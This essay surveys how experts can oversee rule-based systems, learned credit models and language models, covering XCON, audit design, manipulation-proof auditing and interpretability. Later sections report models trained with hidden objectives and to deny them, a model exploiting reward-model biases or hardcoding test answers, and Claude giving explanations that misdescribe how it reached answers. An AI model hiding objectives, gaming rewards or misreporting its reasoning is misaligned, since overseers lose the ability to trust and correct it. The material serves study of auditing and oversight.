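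Few people consult a lawyer about a parking permit or a broken television, so in everyday matters the adviser is usually the government itself, through leaflets, calculators and chatbots. These restate the law in other words or in code, which may change some of its meaning, and most readers can't check the result. In many common law countries the courts give an agency's reading little or no weight, so a person who relied on bad official advice has limited recourse. American courts deferred to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes until the Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo*.

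Her other reservation is that officials may not be specialists. Between 2020 and 2022, 17% to 26% of the staff at Australia's benefits agency were on temporary contracts, compared with 4.2% in 2011/12. The profession also needs specialists who read the same provision in the same way. Researchers have tested whether tax preparers and people who translate statutes into code do this.

Crawford's argument is stronger on planning than on catching mistakes. People who have to arrange their lives around the law need to be able to find out what it requires, and experts who understand it are no substitute for that. A small profession might be enough to catch mistakes if the mistakes reach it, but her figures give reason to doubt that they do.

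### XCON, a rule base with its own specialists

In the 1980s the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) ran a fair test of the specialist model on machine rules. Customers chose their own components, and some orders lacked essential parts or combined parts that would not work together. Technical editors checked the orders by hand and became a bottleneck. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote a program, first called R1 and later XCON, to do the job with if-then rules. For example, if an order included a disk drive but no controller for it, a rule might tell the program to add the controller. McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how the program corrected and completed each order and drew diagrams showing how the 90 or so components fitted together.

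People wrote all of these rules and could read each one, but maintaining them was still hard. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984), DEC received XCON in 1980 with about 750 rules and found that it couldn't simply keep the program running as Carnegie Mellon had designed it. Most of the engineers DEC assigned to the job were not experts in AI, and none knew the programming language. They needed about a year, and much help from the university, to take over. By then XCON had about 1,000 rules, and it had 2,500 when Polit wrote. To get enough maintainers, DEC set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. It had to train other people to maintain XSEL, a related program that helped sales staff prepare orders, because XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system.

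By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) estimated in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of them changed each year, or about 12 every working day. Wright (1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40% to 50% of the program's product knowledge changed annually. By comparison, the US Code grew by 6% over the 17 months that Bommarito and Katz studied, although that figure doesn't count text that Congress replaced with new text of the same length.

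The specialists did keep XCON working. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, an undated teaching page, credits it with processing 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95% to 98% accuracy, and saving $25 million a year. If that accuracy held throughout, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders were wrong. Soloway and colleagues also call its performance satisfactory but report that it was becoming increasingly hard to change. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier and began rewriting the whole system in it.

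XCON had several advantages that most decision systems lack. DEC owned both the program and the expertise. It could also learn fairly soon that a configuration was wrong, because a computer with a missing part doesn't work. A lender, by contrast, never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. None of these accounts reports how many faulty rules the maintainers found or missed. XCON is therefore evidence that specialists can keep thousands of rules in service at a high cost, but it provides little evidence of how often they catch errors.

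### What carries over to learned models

XCON's maintainers could at least ask why a rule was there. Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), examines what happens when nobody can answer that question. She starts with ordinary American rule-making, in which an agency that proposes a regulation usually has to publish it with its data and reasoning, invite comments, and respond to the major criticisms in the final version. Judges seldom have the expertise to redo the analysis, so they check the record to see whether the agency considered the important factors and reasoned consistently.

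Strandburg argues that these explanations hold agencies to account and also help officials, who tend to notice gaps and inconsistencies in their reasons when they have to write them out. Outsiders can point out situations the officials forgot. Few individuals comment on most proposals, so such feedback often depends on advocacy groups that have built up their own expertise.

She then asks how much of this survives when the agency uses a learned model, and finds that a good deal does. The agency can still explain:

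- which parts of the decision it has automated and which it has left to people
- what the model predicts, and how well that stands in for what the agency cares about
- which facts the model takes into account
- how officials should combine its output with other information
- where the training data came from and how the model performed in tests

Experts could find serious mistakes in the choice of what a model predicts without examining its weights. In Strandburg's example, a judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit a serious crime if released before trial, but the available data may record arrests for any crime, which is a loose and biased substitute. A criminologist could object to that choice after reading a short description of the data.

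The agency cannot explain how the model gets from the facts to the output, and Strandburg identifies two safeguards that this weakens. The first is reading a rule in advance to imagine where it will go wrong. She notes that the doctors and data scientists in the pneumonia case could in principle have foreseen that the records of asthmatic patients were misleading, but they noticed only when they read a model they could understand.

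The second safeguard is discretion. An official can enforce a blood alcohol limit without knowing why legislators chose that number, but a judge who may depart from a recommended sentence has to know what the recommendation already takes into account. If it comes from an inscrutable model, she can't tell whether it already accounts for the fact that troubles her.

Post-hoc explanations can sometimes help people spot a model's faults. Strandburg describes a model that distinguished wolves from dogs well on its training photographs, where the wolves were almost always in snow, but failed on a larger set. Nearly everyone who saw approximate explanations of its outputs realised that it relied on the snow. However, that error ran through the whole training set, and she expects faults in rare cases to be harder to spot. She concludes that rule-makers will anticipate problems better if they can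 read the rule. She thinks the legislature or the public should decide whether a model's benefits outweigh the loss of a readable rule.

The other features of law carry over to models unevenly. Amendment requires parts that a person can change separately. Additive models have them, which is why a doctor could delete the asthma term. In a neural network, the same weights usually contribute to many outputs, so retraining to correct one kind of mistake can change decisions that nobody complained about. Precedent works because later judges read the earlier ruling and apply its reasons. Correcting one output of a model gives no reasons to apply to the next case unless the agency writes a rule to override the model, which reviewers must then maintain as well. Adversarial argument requires both sides to see the same material. Strandburg notes that many agencies buy their models from outside firms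 under confidentiality agreements, which can keep information even from the agencies themselves.

Such contracts also make it harder for a profession to form. Lawyers who specialise in tax know both the rules and how to read them. For learned models, that knowledge is divided between data scientists and experts in the subject. Strandburg compares data scientists with empirical economists, who have to learn a subject or work closely with people who know it before their models are useful. That collaboration is difficult when the data scientists work for another company and may not speak freely.

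Defenders of the specialist model can reply that software companies already cope with this problem. No engineer at a large software company has read all of its code. Each team maintains one part, engineers record who changed what and why, and automated tests catch some of the damage when one team's change affects another's work. DEC divided its work similarly when it gave XSEL its own maintainers.

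The argument for dividing review among specialists is strong for a system assembled from several components. If a benefits agency uses one model to read letters, a second to estimate income and a written rule to decide eligibility, different specialists can review each, and someone can check what passes between them. The argument is much weaker for a single large network. Engineers divide a program into parts before they write it, but training does not normally divide a network by subject into parts that a tax expert or a cardiologist could take charge of. Researchers would first have to find usable parts inside the trained network, and then persuade specialists that those parts are labelled correctly.

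## The case for testing what a system does instead of reading its rules

Reviewers can see what a neural network does without finding usable parts inside it. Anyone with access to a lender's network can submit ten thousand applications, real or invented, and count how many it refuses from each racial group. Supporters of such behavioural audits would let owners use whatever model predicts best and have reviewers focus on the cases where they expect harm, much as outside bodies already do with the most capable AI models.

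Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) worked out the economics of this view in *Unpacking the Black Box*, whose first version called the problem a complexity–oversight trade-off. A regulator who allows only models simple enough to read in full loses the accuracy of complex ones, but if she allows complex models, she is less able to notice when an owner has tilted one in its own favour.

### A regulator who sees only a summary

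Blattner and colleagues describe a game between a regulator and a lender whose aims partly differ. The lender wants a credit score that predicts repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator wants accuracy too, but she also cares about something else, such as equal treatment of racial groups. The lender's formula has too many numbers to communicate, or the lender wants to protect it as a trade secret, so the regulator has to work from a simplified version. The game has three steps:

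1. The regulator picks a few variables, such as past defaults, and sets the weight that the score must appear to give each of them.
2. The lender studies its data and builds the most accurate model it can, of any complexity, that will meet those requirements.
3. An auditor fits a linear formula containing only the chosen variables to the model's scores. The regulator rejects the model unless the fitted weights are the ones she set.

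The auditor needs only a list of applicants and their scores, so nobody has to read the model. The lender follows the regulator's instructions on the chosen variables and does as it pleases with everything else.

The regulator could instead ban complex models and make the lender use a linear formula with a few variables, which she can control completely. She then loses whatever the other variables could have told the lender about its applicants. Write L for the score the lender would choose freely and R for the score the regulator would choose. Blattner and colleagues prove that the ban is the worse option for her exactly when

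error in summarising (L − R) < error in summarising R

Each error is the average squared error of the best linear formula with a few variables. The left side is her loss from letting the lender choose freely whatever the summary doesn't cover, and the right side is her loss from the ban. A very complex model can therefore be worth allowing if the disagreement about it is simple. The ban is better if the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or if a short formula already comes close to the score she wants.

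Some disagreements don't require an audit. Suppose a vendor has tuned a medical screening tool to its own sample of patients, and a hospital treats a different mix. If the tool can use any pattern in the data, and the vendor has plenty of data on every kind of patient, the tool gives the best available prediction for each kind, so the mix doesn't matter. A tool with only a few variables has to give up accuracy on some kinds of patient to gain it on others, and the vendor and the hospital would want different trade-offs.

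### A small lending example

Blattner and colleagues illustrate the choice of audit with two facts about a loan applicant: whether she has defaulted before, and whether she has a line of credit secured on her home. The lender counts the credit line in an applicant's favour because borrowers who have one usually repay. The regulator expects these borrowers to do worse in a recession, and so wants the credit line to count against them.

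These numbers are invented. Half of all applicants have defaulted before, and 30% of each half have a home credit line. Each score is a predicted chance of repayment, in percent. In the audited columns, the lender has adjusted its model just enough to pass the audit.

| Applicant | Lender's choice | Regulator's choice | Audit on past default | Audit on credit line | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
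| No default, no credit line | 90 | 90 | 84 | 90 | 85.5 |
| No default, credit line | 95 | 75 | 89 | 75 | 85.5 |
| Default, no credit line | 70 | 70 | 64 | 70 | 65.5 |
| Default, credit line | 75 | 55 | 69 | 55 | 65.5 |

An auditor who wants a summary that captures as much of the lender's score as possible will ask about past default, because it moves the score by 20 points and a home credit line moves it by only 5. Such a summary is called an average explanation, and many standard tools for explaining models aim for it. Under the regulator's preferred scores, people without a default average 85.5 and people with one average 65.5, so she requires those averages. The lender complies by subtracting 6 points from every score. It passes the audit, but a home credit line still raises an applicant's score by 5 points.

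A targeted explanation covers the variables where the regulator suspects the lender's aims differ from hers. If she asks about the credit line, the lender has to take 20 points off everyone who has one, and the scores then match her choice exactly.

The last column shows a ban that leaves the lender able to use only past default. Its average squared difference from the regulator's choice is about 47, compared with 84 for the audit on past default, which targets the wrong variable, and zero for the audit on the credit line, which targets the right one. The credit-line audit gets to zero only because the disagreement concerns a single variable. If the disagreement were spread over fifty variables, an audit covering five would remove only part of it.

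### Results on real credit files

Blattner and colleagues then tried the same policies on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. Their simulated lender used XGBoost on 518 variables, none of which was race. The lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%. The regulator wanted similar scores for minority and other applicants. The simple model was a linear formula with five variables, and each audit also used five variables. The table gives the results on files not used in training.

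| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average score (points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, average explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

These details come from the 2023 version. The latest version, from May 2024, gives the same headline gaps of 4.5 points, 0.9 points and close to zero. Its introduction says a simple model reduces the approval gap by only 1.0 points, but the 2023 table shows the regulator's simple model reducing it by 3.5 points, to 1.0.

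The targeted audit did well on approvals, and its score predicted repayment better than either simple model. Its approval gap vanished at one particular cutoff, but the two groups' average scores still differed by 4.0 points, slightly more than under the regulator's simple model. That difference could matter because lenders may also use scores to set credit terms.

The comparison is also a hard test for the simple models because they used only five variables. A linear formula that used all the variables had an error of 0.0959, close to the 0.0934 of the unaudited complex model. So most of the simple models' loss in accuracy came from dropping variables, and a readable model with forty variables might have lost much less. The comparison, like Rudin's proposed ban, depends heavily on which models count as readable.

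In a second test, the regulator cared about accuracy in a recession. Blattner and colleagues assumed that people whom lenders had recently turned down would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise. Both audits reduced the recession error from 0.178 to about 0.156, while the regulator's best simple model reached only 0.175. Targeting the audit made little difference because similar records of missed payments predicted both ordinary defaults and recession defaults. The audited models had a larger error in good times, about 0.124 instead of 0.093.

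The theory assumes that the regulator knows the population of applicants and how the lender's aims differ from hers. It also assumes that the lender predicts as well as the data allow. The argument is therefore strongest for distortions that someone already suspects, and much weaker for unintended errors.

### What random tests can show

Reviewers can test a system on random cases without knowing where its errors might be. If the system fails on a share p of cases, it passes 3,000 random tests with probability (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% for p = 0.1%. A reviewer who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, 10 million uses would still produce about 10,000 failures.

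If a system passes every test, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that it fails less than once in a million uses requires it to pass about 3 million tests. Testing has a great advantage over reading because 3,000 tests give the same assurance about a four-line rule list as about a network with billions of weights.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

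- The reviewer draws the tests at random from the cases the system will actually face. Tests on last year's applicants give a limit for last year's applicants.
- The tests are independent. A hundred near-copies of one application tell the reviewer little more than a single copy.
- The reviewer recognises every failure. A wrongly refused borrower looks like any other refused borrower, so this is a demanding assumption for lending.
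- The system behaves the same way in use as it did in the tests.

A system with a low overall failure rate can also fail often for a small group. If 1% of applicants are recent immigrants, about 30 of the 3,000 tests will involve one, and if all 30 pass, the reviewer can conclude only that the failure rate for that group is below about 10%. She can draw another 3,000 tests from that group alone, but she first has to think to check that group.

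Sampling can also measure the differences in approval rates that the regulator in the lending study cared about. With 1,500 applicants from each of two groups, the measured gap is accurate to within about three percentage points. That is enough to detect the unaudited lender's 4.5-point gap, but not to distinguish a one-point gap from none.

### When the owner can change the model

The last of those assumptions fails if the owner shows the auditor one model and then uses another. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies how far an auditor can guard against this. It measures fairness by demographic parity, which compares the rates at which two groups receive a favourable decision. The set-up follows earlier work by Yan and Zhang. The owner discloses what type of model it uses, and the auditor then submits cases and records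 the answers. The owner may then switch to another model of the same type, but the new model must give the same answers on those cases, because the auditor could easily check them again.

The theorem covers models flexible enough to fit any data. For these models, no way of choosing test cases gives a better guarantee than random sampling with the right number of cases from each group, because the auditor can't learn anything about one applicant from the model's answer about another.

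Suppose two groups have 500 applicants each, and an auditor tests 50 from each group and finds equal approval rates. The owner could then switch to a model that keeps those 100 decisions but approves everyone else in one group and refuses everyone else in the other, which produces a gap of 90 points. Testing a different 50 from each group would not narrow the range of possible gaps. To rule out a gap of more than 5 points, the auditor would have to test 95% of each group.

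Despite the theorem, an ordinary random sample measures a model's approval gap well if the owner keeps the same model. The theorem limits what an auditor can guarantee about a model that the owner might substitute later. It also describes a worst case, in which a lender approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other. A lender that did this would lose a great deal of money.

Godinot and colleagues also tested ordinary models on records of students, defendants and census respondents, with audits covering 10% of each dataset. On the census and student records, the most flexible models were nearly as hard to audit as the theoretical worst case. The effect was much weaker on the defendant records. The model settings that best predicted new cases were mostly easy to audit, so an honest owner would tend to end up with an auditable model.

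A dishonest owner could choose the settings that are hardest to audit. In ten of the twelve combinations of model type and dataset, doing so lowered the best available accuracy by less than 1%. An owner that then switched to an unfair model might lose more accuracy, because that figure is for the best model available under those settings.

*Under manipulations* assumes that the owner answers truthfully during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) instead lets the owner change any answer, and shows that a few well-chosen changes can hide a disparity. If the smaller group in the audit has 100 people, for example, each changed answer moves its approval rate by one point. An owner with a 15-point gap can then meet a limit of 5 points by changing only about ten answers, even if the audit covers thousands of people.

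*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) finds that prior knowledge of the cases makes an auditor harder to fool, but that owners can exploit that knowledge if it is public. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) extends the 2024 theorem by working out what an audit can certify with a limited budget.

Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more access than submitting cases gives them or certificates that the owner must produce and others can check with little effort. A regulator could also require the owner to deposit a frozen copy of the model, sample from that copy, and have an inspector check that the system in use matches it. That would remove both kinds of cheating, but the inspector would need access to the deployed system, which many owners would resist.

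### Changing conditions, reasons and rare cases

Even an honest owner's model can go wrong when conditions change after testing. Defenders of testing reply that a regulator can simulate some changes in advance. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish rules that apply before a firm trains its model, rules for the trained model before release, and rules about what happens afterwards. They think the second kind is especially promising. A regulator can run a finished lending model through a simulated recession before it has refused anyone a loan or ruined a borrower. She can't do this with human loan officers, because nobody can write out in full how they will decide. But she can simulate only the changes she thinks of, and inspecting a model before release may cost more than measuring its results.

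Waiting for results may not show whether a lender behaved badly, since many defaults may mean that it took reckless risks or that a recession surprised everyone. In their 2021 version, Blattner and colleagues argue that a regulator who only punishes bad results pushes even well-meaning lenders to be too cautious, for instance by refusing every risky applicant in case the economy turns. They later suggest combining checks before release with fines for bad outcomes.

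*Regulating Black-Box Medicine* makes a related proposal for the US Food and Drug Administration. Developers would disclose information about their algorithms, and hospitals, insurers and other providers would add continuing feedback from real use to the agency's review. Such feedback is easier to gather in medicine than in lending, because a hospital usually learns what happened to its patients.

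Testing works less well when someone must give reasons for a decision. The homeowner whom a lender refuses has a legal right to specific reasons, and a report that her group's approval rate is within two points of another's doesn't give her any. A tester could look for one without reading the model by resubmitting her application with one fact changed. If the lender approves her when her accounts average five years old instead of three, their age is a true and useful reason for the refusal. But several single changes might each reverse the refusal, as in Taylor's example of the applicant who fell one point short, and someone would still have to choose among them.

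Such a test also can't show why a lender should care about the age of an applicant's accounts. Blattner and colleagues accept that their summaries describe only the finished model, and that the law may also require an account of how the lender built it. A sentencing judge needs even more, because she has to explain why the sentence is right for that defendant. For decisions like these, testing can supplement a readable rule or a written justification, but it can't replace either.

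Rare cases are the hardest problem for an audit meant to catch mistakes. An error that affects one case in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of never appearing in 3,000 random tests, and at 10 million uses it would harm 1,000 people. The standard reply is to choose test cases deliberately instead of at random. A tester could have caught the asthma error in the pneumonia models by switching asthma on and off in a patient's record and noticing that the predicted risk of death fell when it was on. But she would have had to think of asthma first, whereas the doctors who read the rule found the error without looking for it.

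Still, testers can improve their lists of suspected errors over time using complaints, past failures and specialists' advice. Testing for these will catch many of the errors that people can imagine or have already suffered from. To find the others, testers need clues from elsewhere, most obviously from inside the model.

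## The case for giving experts tools to look inside large models

Doctors caught the asthma error because they could read the rule that contained it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to give experts the same chance with neural networks, so they build tools that break a network's computation into parts a person can label, examine and test. An expert with these tools might find a fault that testers hadn't thought to look for, or notice that a model had reached the right answer for a bad reason. Supporters expect that a reviewer will need to study only the parts involved in a given case, much as a lawyer reads only the relevant statutes.

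Most of this research concerns language models, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which can look inside its own Claude models, as outsiders rarely can. The company has an interest in the method's success, but its researchers have also published several of the most discouraging results.

### From neurons to features

A typical neuron in a language model responds to a mixture of unrelated things, unlike the hidden neurons in the toy tomato network, which each stood for a rule that a person could state. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly to superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Experts can instead examine patterns of activity called features, which usually match one concept, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas.

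To find features, Ameisen and colleagues train a second network to stand in for part of the first. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through many layers. Its attention layers carry information from one token to another. Its MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) use neurons to process the information at each token. The second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the output of the MLPs with features in place of neurons. Its training makes this number as small as possible:

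score = (error in reproducing the MLP outputs) + λ × (penalty for active features)

Rudin's score for rule lists has the same form, but it penalizes every rule in the list, while this penalty applies only to features that are active on a given token. The total number of features can therefore be very large. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token.

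The researchers swap the transcoder in for the MLPs to produce a replacement model. Its output often differs from the original's, so they patch it for each prompt they study by copying the original's attention patterns and adding a correction wherever the features don't reproduce the MLPs' output. The patched version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It may still compute that output by different steps, so the procedure ends with an experiment on the original model.

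### Tracing one answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts is an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completes with "Austin". It might work out that the state is Texas and then recall the capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers investigate in five steps:

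1. They run the prompt and record which features are active.
2. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer, and draw these contributions as arrows. The drawing, which also includes the input tokens and the corrections, is called an attribution graph.
3. They prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explanation.
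4. They read samples of text in which each remaining feature is active, label it, and gather related features into groups such as "Texas" or "say a capital".
5. They return to the original model, suppress or replace one of the groups, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic in the second step. Suppose a Texas feature has a strength of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. A "say a capital" feature with a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes another 1.2. If the "say Austin" feature needs a total of at least 3 to switch on, the combined 3.2 is enough. Without Texas, the total is 1.2, so the graph predicts that suppressing the Texas feature will stop the model from answering "Austin".

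The experiments on Haiku largely agreed with the graph. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the "say a capital" features mostly unchanged, and made the model output other state capitals. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

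Reviewers can't reliably get the same information by asking the model, because its explanation may not match how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives two examples. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses one path that estimates the total and another that works out the last digit, but when asked how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. In another test, researchers gave Claude a hard mathematics problem with a wrong hint and found it working backwards from the hint to produce steps that led to the hinted answer. An agency that asked a model to justify a decision could likewise end up with a justification on file that doesn't describe how the model made the decision.

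### What tracing costs and leaves out

In March 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding a circuit (the features behind one output and the links between them) took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, though checking it can take longer. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of work.

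Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so that year and a half might produce 250 useful accounts. Each graph explains the choice of only one token. To account for every word of a 300-word refusal letter, a reviewer would need at least 300 graphs, or 900 hours, so she would have to choose a few words that mattered.

Even a successful graph leaves a lot out. Because the method copies the model's attention patterns, it can't explain why the model attended to one part of the text and not another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traced its answer, B, to a feature marking the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Similarly, a graph might show a benefits reviewer that a model relied on one line of a claimant's letter,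 but not why it relied on that line.

The corrections can't be interpreted at all, and they are worst on unusual inputs, where an auditor would most like help. When someone disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals, almost every node on the disguised words was a correction, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

Graphs show only active features, yet some errors happen because a feature is inactive. By default, Haiku responds that it can't answer a question, and features for familiar names switch that default off. If a name activates those features but the model has little information about the person, it may invent an answer. To explain the invented answer, a researcher needs to find out why the "can't answer" feature was inactive, but that feature won't be in the graph unless the researcher suspects it and adds it.

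Labels are another source of error. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check each label against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found that they had mislabelled many features. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing any total ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be less reliable for subjects such as degrees of refusal, where no such check exists.

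Lindsey and colleagues warn that an audit with their method would be quite likely to miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing should reduce a reviewer's suspicion only modestly. She can't use 3,000 reassuring graphs to put an upper limit on the failure rate, as she could with 3,000 random tests without a failure.

The method is more useful for finding things to test. The researchers set out to show that Claude doesn't plan its rhymes, but found that it often picked the rhyming word before starting the line. They would not have designed a test for something they did not expect, although they acknowledge that they did not run a blind comparison with other methods. Once testers use a graph to identify a possible fault, they can easily check for it across thousands of cases.

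### Games with a hidden objective

Auditing games measure how often investigators with such tools succeed. One team plants a fault in a model, and others who don't know what it is try to find it, much as researchers use seeded errors to test reviewers of rules. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known example, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 and in which three of four human teams discovered the model's hidden objective.

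Lindsey and colleagues also traced a model whose goal was to get high scores by exploiting known biases in reward models, the auxiliary models that rate a language model's answers during training. One of the biases favoured chocolate in recipes, and when they asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate". Features for the biases were active in every conversation, but the graph showed that ordinary recipe features contributed most to the answer, so training had apparently built the habit in directly. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

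Four teams and one model are too few to compare tools. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model made by Meta, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. The behaviours included inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. Each behaviour has four versions, because the team taught it through either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it, and then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

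The investigators were AI agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated the run 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Agent has the model continue plain text, write the user's side, or start its reply with set words | 34.5–35.0% |
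| Helper model writes many varied opening words | 51.6% |
| Helper model gets the target to write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Helper model writes many plain texts to continue | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not look inside the model. The five that do raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On targets with the stronger training, those five tools lowered average success by 3 to 4 points. On the hardest targets, which had the stronger training and had learned from example conversations, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

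Individual cases are more encouraging. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. Agents that could only chat with the model found this in 1 of 16 runs. Agents that also had a sparse autoencoder, another tool for finding features, found it in 8, because it showed them features about governance and regulation, which led them to ask about policy. Agents with a tool that doesn't look inside the model found it in 15.

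Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful evidence often did not lead to a correct guess. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the test answers, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other runs, the agents never used their tool, or they spent their time on a false lead from it. A human expert might do better, and so might a more capable agent, since Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's main models.

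These success rates come from an easier task than reviewing a real system. The agents knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and they could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real reviewer wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and would have to investigate all ten guesses.

A more basic criticism is that planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow extra training changes a small and readable part of a network's internal activity. A tool that detects those traces may miss a fault that emerged gradually from ordinary training and is spread through the network. Sheshadri and colleagues accept this limitation. It weakens the case for internal tools in particular, because they helped on the models most likely to contain such traces. On the other hand, the researchers trained these models to hide their faults, which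 may make those faults harder to find than an ordinary mistake in a benefits system.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoided this problem by studying odd behaviour that models showed on real users' prompts. They collected 30 responses from the target model to each of tens of thousands of prompts. An AI investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picked out a surprising behaviour and edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways. The model then answered each edited prompt, which showed which edits affected the behaviour.

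In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short program that picks a random whole number. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of one command's output as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The program called its two inputs "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The names had misled Gemma, and it had not followed the arithmetic.

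These edits provide an answer key for testing explanations. The researchers wrote claims such as "renaming the inputs would change this answer". They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. An AI predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also call one of three tools that read the model's internal activity, up to five times. One tool listed active features with their labels, another answered questions about the activity, and the third described it in free text.

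None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone, either for Gemma or a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The result was similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and it held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings to get more out of each tool. The tools changed the predictor's answers but misled it about as much as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour but almost never linked them. The free-text descriptions stated a cause outright for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

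This is good evidence against tools that only list what is active inside a model, at least when an AI predictor uses them. It doesn't test circuit tracing, in which the arrows represent claims about causes and the last step is an intervention. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that intervene, because a predictor could use one to nearly run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

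Their own procedure also strongly supports behavioural testing. A complete investigation cost $1 to $2 in computing fees, so 1,000 investigations would cost at most about $2,000, while tracing 1,000 prompts would take 3,000 hours of expert time. However, editing a prompt shows which words mattered but not what the network did with them. The procedure also starts from responses that already look odd, so it would miss a model that gives normal-looking answers for bad reasons.

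### Finding a fault without being able to fix it

A reviewer who finds a fault usually wants it corrected, and a doctor can correct one in an additive model. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability methods allow similar repairs to language models that sort patients by urgency.

The researchers tested two models on 400 short medical cases, of which doctors had judged 144 hazardous and 256 benign. A doctor wrote half, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. It detected 51 of the 144 hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, detected 65.

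Qwen's internal activity contained much more information about the hazards than its answers did. Basu and colleagues trained a probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, to separate hazardous cases from benign ones, and it reached an AUC of 0.982. That score may partly reflect how they assembled the cases. The doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real messages. A probe that recognised only whether a case was invented would reach about 0.83.

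The researchers then tried four methods of using the internal information to correct the models' answers. The table shows how many missed hazards each method corrected, and how many previously detected hazards the model now missed.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: changing hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: changing random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
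| Qwen: raising 20 hazard-related features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
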